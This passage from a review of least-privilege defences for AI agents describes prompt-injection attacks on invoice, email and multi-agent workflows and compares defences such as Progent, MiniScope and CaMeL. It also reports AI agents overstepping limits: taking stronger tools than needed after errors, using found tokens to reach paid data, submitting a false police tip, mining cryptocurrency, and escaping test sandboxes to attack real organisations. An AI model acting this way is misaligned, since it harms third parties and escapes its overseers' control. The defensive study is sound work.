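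*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to detect such combinations before a company deploys its agents. Least privilege concerns what one agent can access, and least autonomy also covers what could happen if its permissions combined with those of the agents it can influence. One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly.

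In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests a restricted file and another decides whether to release it. The requester cannot approve its own request, but it can write to the queue of evidence that the decider reads before deciding. An attacker who controls the requester could therefore supply false evidence and get the file without either agent exceeding its permissions.

To find such pairs, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

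d = F ÷ 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the resources' sensitivity. The requester can write a market-risk report in the finance division, and the decider can read a deployment policy in engineering. Both divisions belong to operations, which has a depth of 1. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22.

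The example uses two limits. The first is that an agent's permissions, together with those of the agents it can influence, may be no more than 0.5 apart. Both agents pass, since the largest distance for each is 0.22. The second limit is the minimum influence worth examining, also set at 0.22. The requester's influence on the decider just reaches it. The analysis then flags the pair because the requester can influence the decider's decision about something the requester wants.

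This is a useful way to find arrangements that checking agents one at a time would miss, but Parisel demonstrates it only on an invented company. It depends on an accurate map of the organisation and of who can approve what, and it may flag combinations that could never occur in practice. Parisel also acknowledges that the distance doesn't distinguish between operations on the same resource, so reading a database and deleting it are zero apart. The distance would therefore not have shown PocketOS that a token could delete its data as well as read it, though an ordinary review of the token's permissions could have.

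### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). They warn against giving agents broad access and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners applies least privilege in detail. It asks organisations to:

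- give every agent its own identity and keys, and refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted register
- limit each agent to the resources, operations and time its task requires
- replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job ends
- check permissions at every request, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date
- prevent agents from changing their own permissions

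The agencies want a person to approve each action where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. A request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it, which would have stopped the patching agent from destroying the firewall logs. Several of these measures would also have protected PocketOS. A token that expired after its job would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it, and a person would have seen the request to delete the database.

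The guidance tells organisations to find the minimum an agent needs but gives little help in working it out. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat this as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They published the draft in February and invited comments until 2 April. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources, and how an agent can prove its authority to act for a particular person.

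The paper proposes a project to test whether existing identity standards can be adapted to agents, and imposes no requirements. One such standard, OAuth, lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. Booth and colleagues plan to publish a practical guide with examples built from commercial products. The first stage would cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

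Many companies have not taken even the simpler steps. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any option. Yet most agreed that limiting an AI system's access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

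The article doesn't say who ran the survey, but the only company it quotes is Illumio, which sells software for restricting access between computer systems and so benefits from such findings. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, offers a plausible explanation. Companies struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to interrupt work that it has made easier. They therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. Nandakumara advises them to start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would do the most damage, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and block the rest.

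## Working out and enforcing the permissions a task needs

Suppose the finance director tells the invoice agent, "Pay invoice 1041, 380 euros, to supplier S." This instruction specifies an action, an invoice, an amount and a recipient, so software can turn it into a policy, a list of what the agent may do for this one request.

| Part of the policy | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read invoice 1041 and its purchase order; make a payment | The request |
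| Recipient | Supplier S's bank account | The company's register |
| Maximum amount | €380 | The request |
| Number of payments | One | The request, which names one bill |
| Expiry | One hour | A company rule |

The policy is based only on the director's words and the company's own records. It leaves out the invoice because an outsider wrote it. If a model wrote the policy after reading the invoice, a hidden instruction in it could add a fraudster's account to the policy, and every later check would allow the theft.

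The agent then works as usual, but a separate program compares each tool call with the policy before carrying it out. This program contains no language model, so persuasive wording cannot change the result of the check.

| Call the agent proposes | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay €380 to supplier S's account on file | Goes through |
| Pay €380 to supplier S again | Fails, because the policy allows one payment |
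| Pay €380 to any other account | Fails on the recipient |
| Pay €3,800 to supplier S | Fails on the amount |
| Forward the invoice to an outside address | Fails, because no rule allows sending mail |

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden message that supplier S has changed banks. The model may act on it and propose a payment to the new account. The check blocks the payment, and the agent receives an error message but can still pay the account on file.

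Many agents lack such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they limit which tools a model can use but do not, by default, authorise each call. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records limits on time and number of calls in capability tokens, which the software issues at the start of a session and checks at every call. The full system, which also filters inputs and can undo changes, lowered attack success by about 42 per cent on average.

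A request such as "sort out this month's bills" doesn't specify recipients or amounts. Allowing any payment would provide no safeguard, and allowing only reading would leave the bills unpaid. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent first read the bills, match them to purchase orders, and show the director a list of proposed payments. Once the director approves the list, it becomes a precise policy. Software such as PAuth can also try to derive permissions from each part of a request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that the division into parts can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include actions the user didn't intend.

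### Written rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works much like the invoice example. Each rule allows or forbids a tool call when the call's inputs meet certain conditions, and any call that matches no rule fails. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside.

The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

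A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an expansion. Replacing "pay any approved supplier" with "pay supplier S" is a narrowing, while adding permission to send mail is an expansion. A solver, which is a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. Narrowings take effect automatically, but expansions need approval.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest to-do email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs more tools for this, so the model proposes expanding the policy. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model into proposing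 permission to send mail, the solver flags this as another expansion, which the approver can reject.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. OpenAI's GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These figures are for a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. Without updates, the first policy lowered the rate to 2.5 per cent, and careful human review lowered it to zero.

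On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Newer models have lower attack success rates even without Progent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate on AgentDojo was 6.8 per cent without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it.

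*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that hostile text in a tool's results may loosen those policies. The solver can detect that a policy has been loosened, but not whether the task justifies it. In Alice's case, the legitimate and malicious expansions of permissions both came from an email, so somebody had to know to trust Alice's list and not the other message.

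Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the rules. Services such as Gmail already group their functions into "scopes", and a user grants an application one or more of these. MiniScope takes the agent's plan and looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every function in it:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v

Here x_v is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if not, and a scope's cost is the number of functions it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each function separately can give a worse answer. Suppose a task needs functions a and b:

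| Scope | Functions it allows |
|---|---|
| A | a and three others |
| B | b and three others |
| C | a, b and three others |

Choosing the narrowest scope for each function separately can grant more access than a task needs. For example, a task might need functions a and b. Scope A is the narrowest that allows a, and scope B is the narrowest that allows b, but together they allow eight functions. Scope C allows both a and b, and only five functions in total. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one scope.

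Scope C is not strictly smaller than A and B combined, because its three extra functions are not among their six. If C's three delete things and the other six only read, a company might prefer A and B, even though they allow more functions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to settle such choices and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. The "least privilege" for a task may therefore depend on how someone weighs the alternatives.

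MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already hold, once, for the session or permanently. If an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, the user sees an unexpected request for full access to the mailbox. Zhu and colleagues also used the method to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read mail, which required 32 functions, but requested scopes that allowed 50, including changing and deleting mail.

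### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from influencing the plan at all. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For invoice 1041, the program might be:

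1. Fetch the invoice.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the amount.
3. Look up supplier S's account in the register.
4. If the amount is €380, pay it. Otherwise, pass the invoice to a clerk.

A hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, which sends the invoice to the clerk, but it cannot add a step that forwards the mailbox because the program was complete before either model processed the invoice.

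CaMeL also records where each value came from and can check this before a tool runs. If the program had taken the account number from the invoice instead of the register, a policy could refuse the payment because the number came from an outsider. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks catch.

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, which handled notifications.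 That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model received the hidden instruction and added the email.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. In tests with five models on an extension of AgentDojo to teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success, but only modestly for the strongest models.

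A fixed plan works badly when the agent has to discover what the task involves. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result in which CaMeL completed 0 per cent of tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, and suggests that CaMeL cannot handle tasks that develop beyond the first prompt. Alice's to-do list would be such a task. Operating a computer through its screen is also hard to plan in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for this kind of work averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen.

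The rules about data can also be too strict. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two such policies on the AgentDojo benchmark. With only the benchmark's built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7 per cent of tasks. Under a policy that also prohibited consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted content, it completed 33.2 per cent. Such a policy would stop the invoice agent from paying any bill it had just read. Under a policy based on the origin of the data, the agent completed 62.5 per cent.

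### Giving sub-agents only the data they need

An agent cannot leak information it never received. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a design called AgentSandbox. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile, including card numbers and preferences, but does not deal with the outside world. Instead, it creates a temporary agent for each task. A "data minimiser" selects which parts of the profile the temporary agent receives, a firewall checks everything that agent sends or receives, and a filter inspects its answer. The system then discards the temporary agent, along with any hidden instruction it has picked up.

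In one example, a user wants a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a note telling the agent to authorise a $500 payment. A temporary agent that only compares flights doesn't need the card number, so it would have nothing to pay with. The protection is weaker once the agent has to buy the ticket, because it then needs the card and the firewall has to detect the wrong payment.

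Zhang and colleagues report that AgentSandbox kept task success high while substantially reducing privacy risks. The data minimiser adjusts its sharing policy based on how earlier tasks turned out. This saves users from writing rules, but it also means that the policy may not match what a task needs. The firewall's rules are fixed, so they still apply when this happens.

Sub-agents also need limits on what they can do. In *Bounded Agents*, combining two sets of permissions keeps only what both allow, while prohibitions accumulate:

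allowed = allowed₁ ∩ allowed₂

prohibited = prohibited₁ ∪ prohibited₂

If the invoice agent may read bills and pay supplier S, and its translator asks to read bills and send mail, the translator gets permission only to read bills. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar limit to coding agents. Before the agent reads any project files, the software sets the maximum permissions for the whole task, and all sub-agents draw their permissions from that total.

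### Showing only the tools the next step requires

Leaving a tool off the model's list keeps the model from choosing it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which recalculates the list at every step. Each tool comes with a description of what must be true before it runs, what becomes true afterwards, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. For example, the payment tool requires the fact "payment confirmed", which only a trusted confirmation step can establish, and the tool stays off the list until then.

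The software searches for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The software chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of tool calls plus λ times their total risk. Low-risk tools count as 0, medium-risk tools as 1 and high-risk tools as 4. Suppose an agent could finish a task with either one high-risk call or three low-risk ones. If λ is 2, the single call scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the three calls score 3, so the software chooses the three calls. If λ is 0.25, the single call scores 2 and the software chooses it, but the high-risk tool is still hidden from the model without authorisation, so the task may fail. In the experiments, half the tasks that needed authorisation failed when λ was 0.5, and none failed when it was 2.

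Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark, RiskGate, with seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Injected instructions triggered a dangerous call in 25 per cent of trials when the software showed every tool useful for the next step, regardless of risk, and in none with gating. Under both methods, every model completed all the tasks that needed authorisation. Gating used about 17 per cent more tokens, partly because of the extra confirmation steps.

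The zero follows almost directly from the design, since a model cannot call a missing tool. In practice, the defence depends on outsiders being unable to fake the authorisation, and Iyer and Babu show that it fails if they can. In RiskGate, opening an email can confirm a recipient, using verified information about the message and not its text. That may be enough for sending a reply, but verifying the sender of an invoice doesn't establish that the bank account is right. Gating also stops checking once it has revealed the payment tool, so the invoice company would still need a rule about recipients.

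### Making privilege a cost the planner can see

The methods above limit what an agent can do, but they don't give it a reason to prefer the smaller of two permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a proposal from October 2026, would charge for permissions by the minute. The agent starts with a small set of free permissions and can borrow others for a limited time from a budget that slowly refills. It sees each price in advance and can save budget by returning a permission early. The price is

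cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

where w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering) and h rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the combination already present)

One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change something outside. A coding assistant that reads comments from the public already has the first of these, so s is 1.5 and permission to read a public project's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to that project adds a way to change something outside, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

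In a simulated repair of a faulty program, the agent borrows read access first, borrows write access only after finding the fault, and returns both when it finishes. This uses 93 units of its budget, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction makes the agent collect private code. It obtains read access to eight private projects before the budget runs out, but it can't publish anything, because writing to a public project would complete the forbidden combination. The software keeps a record that the session has handled private data even after the access expires.

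The same rule would hinder the invoice agent, because it reads untrusted input in suppliers' emails, handles sensitive bank details, and makes payments, which change something outside the system. The company would have to approve an exception for each payment or pass checked data to a separate session that makes the payment.

Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme, but a team with some of the same members has tested whether labelling tools with their power and a cost from 1 to 10 changes which ones agents choose. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models on the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, in which agents often choose a stronger tool than they need. The labels reduced premature use of stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels in the same format that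 gave response times did not reduce it. On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed use of the stronger tool until the ordinary ones had failed once. Combining these labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and in the best case the share of tasks completed without a stronger tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. Almost half the tasks still fell short of that standard, so labels cannot replace enforcement.

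### Wrong policies and too many questions

All these designs depend on a person or a program knowing what the task needs. Zhu and colleagues gave models the agent's plan and a full description of the available scopes, then compared their choices with MiniScope's. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the minimal set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and two open models in 20 to 34 per cent. The stronger models usually erred by granting too much, while the open models also often granted too little for the plan to work. On tasks involving several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12 per cent more functions than necessary on average, and those of Qwen 3, an open model, more than twice as many. Newer models may do better, but the models tested had an easier job than a policy writer who has only the user's words.

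A person can correct a bad policy only if they pay attention to it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. At that rate, someone who clicks "yes" every time will nearly always make the choice they would have made anyway, so it is easy to stop reading the prompts. The figure does not prove that people approve by habit, since many of the prompts were probably reasonable.

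Designers can have the software ask users fewer permission questions by making each question cover a larger group of actions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. A simulated user who judged each request with a model's help faced four times as many questions when the software asked about individual functions instead of groups. But approving a group also approves actions that the user may not have considered.

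The table compares the designs on attacks stopped, legitimate work lost, the burden on users and delay. The attack figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Attack success without and with it | Legitimate work lost | Burden on users | Delay or extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% (AgentDojo, GPT-4o) | Little on AgentDojo, much more on another benchmark | Approval for 6% of policy updates | Less than CaMeL |
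| MiniScope | No rate measured | None if the user approves the scopes | Approval on 18–60% of requests | 1–6% |
| CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.2% (teams of agents, five models) | All of it on AgentDyn | None in this test | More than Progent |
| AgentSandbox | Lower, with no comparable rate | Little | Sometimes a question before sharing more data | Several extra checks per task |
| Causal gating | 25% → 0% (RiskGate, seven models) | None with λ at 2 | Confirmation of some risky actions | 17% more tokens |
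| Elastic least privilege | Untested | Untested | A request when the budget is too small | Untested |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a rival defence, compared Progent with CaMeL. On tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks. Progent blocked 88.4 per cent, with a task-success score of 93.7 per cent and a delay of about four seconds. On Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7 per cent of attacks, but its task-success score fell to 69.2 per cent. Progent's good result on AgentDojo may not hold for tasks whose needs are harder to predict.

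The designs also differ in how much a company has to rebuild. MiniScope uses the scopes that services already offer, and Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. CaMeL requires a different kind of agent, and causal gating needs a reliable description of every tool.

For the invoice agent, written rules on recipients and amounts look like the best choice. The company already keeps the necessary records, and wrongly blocking a payment takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time, while wrongly approving one can lose the whole amount. A general office assistant has no equivalent of the supplier register, so its users must either answer more questions or grant it broader permissions.

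### Harm within the permissions granted

Even a perfectly enforced policy doesn't prevent harm from actions it permits. The policy for invoice 1041 sets a maximum of €380, so a hidden instruction could make the agent pay only €1, which would use up the one permitted payment and leave the bill overdue. Requiring exactly €380 would prevent this, but only if someone thinks to include that requirement.

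MiniScope cannot stop an attack that uses another function in the same scope, or the same function with different inputs. An agent with permission to send Slack messages can therefore send one to the wrong colleague. Progent can restrict the recipient but does not control what the agent writes in its answer to the user, so a hidden instruction could still produce a false summary of a contract. It also cannot stop an attacker from influencing a choice between permitted options. Shi and colleagues therefore left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests, because each persuaded the agent to recommend a different but genuine hotel.

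The request itself may also be mistaken. If supplier S bills for goods it never delivered and the director asks the agent to pay, the recipient, amount and purchase order all match, so every check passes and the company loses €380. Catching this would require a warehouse record showing whether the goods arrived.

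## Agents that take more access than the task needs

The checks on invoice 1041 were there mainly to stop outsiders from misleading the agent. But an agent can also take more access than it needs when nobody is attacking it, often because an ordinary step has failed. Suppose the invoice agent looks up a purchase order and the accounts system returns an error. The agent could then:

- use an administrator's tool that the company has also given it, although a second try at the lookup would have worked
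- log in with a colleague's password that it finds in an old email
- get past the controls that keep it off the rest of the company's network

The agent has permission to use the administrator's tool, so a policy that lists permitted tools would allow the call. Nobody meant the agent to have the colleague's password, but the accounts system will accept it. If the agent gets past the network controls, it bypasses a limit that somebody set up to keep it out.

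### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents choose a stronger tool when a weaker one would do. They built ToolPrivBench, which Parkinson and colleagues used to test privilege labels. In each of its 544 simulated scenarios, the agent receives a harmless request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Each tool can complete the task alone. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this, because an agent that needs a stronger tool is right to use it.

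The first call to a weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the next call works, while the stronger tools work the first time. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small Qwen model called the ordinary enrolment tool and got a message saying that the service was briefly unavailable and to retry. The model then switched to an administrator's tool that forces the entry and skips the usual checks. This enrolled the student, but retrying the ordinary tool would have done so too.

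The choice of a tool h is over-privileged if

p(t) < p(h) for some tool t in U

Here p is a tool's privilege level, and U is the set of tools that could complete the task and the agent hasn't ruled out. If the agent hasn't tried a less privileged tool, the benchmark counts that tool as still available. An agent's score is the share of scenarios in which it makes an over-privileged choice within five turns.

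Six of the eleven models exceeded 30 per cent. The highest rates were 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 55.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

Most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed an error. It chose a stronger tool 5 times before trying any weaker one, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. Those 53 cases are 9.7 per cent of the scenarios. Counting only the model's first choices would have given a rate of 0.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make an agent doubt that the weaker tools can do the job, but they leave the mechanism to later research.

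The models also differed in how they exceeded what the task needed. Llama 3.1 8B bypassed a safety check in 74 per cent of the scenarios that allowed it, and used an administrator's authority in 73 per cent of those that offered it. It affected more people or systems than necessary in only 28 per cent of the relevant scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet most often made a permanent change where a temporary one would have been enough.

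The benchmark is somewhat artificial because a retry always works. On a real system, an agent can't know whether an outage will last a second or a day, and a user with a deadline might want it to use the administrator's tool. The agent could still ask the user first.

### Training agents to prefer less privilege

Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that told the agent to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. The prompt lowered the rates, but it worked less well once the weaker tools began to fail, as did Parkinson and colleagues' labels.

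Ordinary safety training did not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Harmful behaviour before | After | Over-privileged tool use before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 67.4 | 10.5 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.9 | 6.7 | 50.4 | 60.7 |

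The training taught the models to recognise bad requests, but enrolling a student is a legitimate request, and the agent goes wrong only in how it carries it out.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained models specifically for restraint. First, the models learned from 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compares the tools' privileges and treats a temporary error as a reason to retry. They then practised on new tasks, with these basic rewards:

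| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with weaker tools only | 1 |
| Tried all the weaker tools first, but did not complete the task with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. The rate fell to 39.7 per cent for a model half that size, and to 18.9 per cent for a version of the smaller model that reasons at length before acting. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

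This is a large improvement, but in both the practice tasks and the benchmark, tools failed once and then worked. The models may have partly learned to retry failed tools, which always works here but wouldn't help if a tool were really broken. An agent that still seeks excess privilege in more than a quarter of such cases also needs some other limit.

### Using access found along the way

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Claude models have done similar things on public websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted real forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

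Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers, and used them to get data that the government charges for. In another case, a company researcher was using the same model for ordinary work. The model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token, and used one to query the agency's database without paying.

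It is debatable whether the model had permission in these cases. The servers accepted the tokens, and the agency gives its token to anyone who visits. But a website issues such a token so that a browser can display a page, and its owner charged for the underlying data. An agent that assumes it may do anything a server accepts will miss limits that the owner expressed only as a price or a rule.

One of the submitted forms shows how a list of prohibitions can fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip from a supposed witness. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic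 found the tip more than two months later, a delay that the police called unacceptable. An allow list that let the model only read pages would have prevented the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Anthropic judged that the cases had done minimal harm, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

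A test of newer models suggests that this behaviour has become less common. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving the sandbox. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside it.

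| Model | Share of scenarios (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so its low score was not due to a lack of skill. It may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its public version voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

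### Crossing a boundary

An early case involved ROME, a coding agent trained partly by practising tasks in sandboxes. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, describes these sandboxes as secure, but during training the agent used some of the available computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which was not part of any task. Its developers saw the mining as a side effect of rewarding an agent that uses tools freely, and concluded that the safety and control of such models were still underdeveloped. Their explanation seems incomplete, because mining didn't help the agent finish its tasks.

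A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test they were taking. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that the incident affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported.

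OpenAI treated the incident as more than a security failure, concluding that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. In a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, it said it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during tests and its monitoring. Monitoring might have given an early warning, since the activity leading up to the breach began in May, according to Fortune (2026), and the main attack did not begin until 8 July.

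OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

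- Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped when it recognised that another target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5 per cent of the time.
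- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach and tried to abandon the task. The command for stopping didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into somebody else's machine.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have inferred what a model believed from what the model wrote. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

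Anthropic changed the record of the incident in several ways and let Opus 4.7 continue from there. The model responded much more to evidence about authorisation. It already knew that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it.

| Change to the record | How often the model acted on the company's system (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Proof that the company had existed for years | 67 |
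| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23 |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 |

The original instructions did not specify which systems the exercise covered. Stating the task's limits clearly would have taken almost no effort and would probably have prevented this attack, though it might not have been enough for Mythos 5.

### Whether agents acquire capabilities

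After incidents like these, people may say that an agent "acquired" a capability. The word can refer to three different changes, which call for different responses.

| What changed | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model gained a skill | It succeeds at a task that it used to fail with the same access | A model becomes good at finding security flaws |
| The agent gained access | It could already do the task, but lacked the key or connection | The PocketOS agent finds a token |
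| The agent applied an old skill in a new way | It had the skill and the access all along | An agent that has used the ordinary tools switches to the administrator's |

AI systems gain new skills mainly through training, sometimes without developers intending it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview became good at hacking although Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. A deployed agent's weights normally stay the same during a task, so it can't gain skills through training then. It can still gain some skill from a manual it finds.

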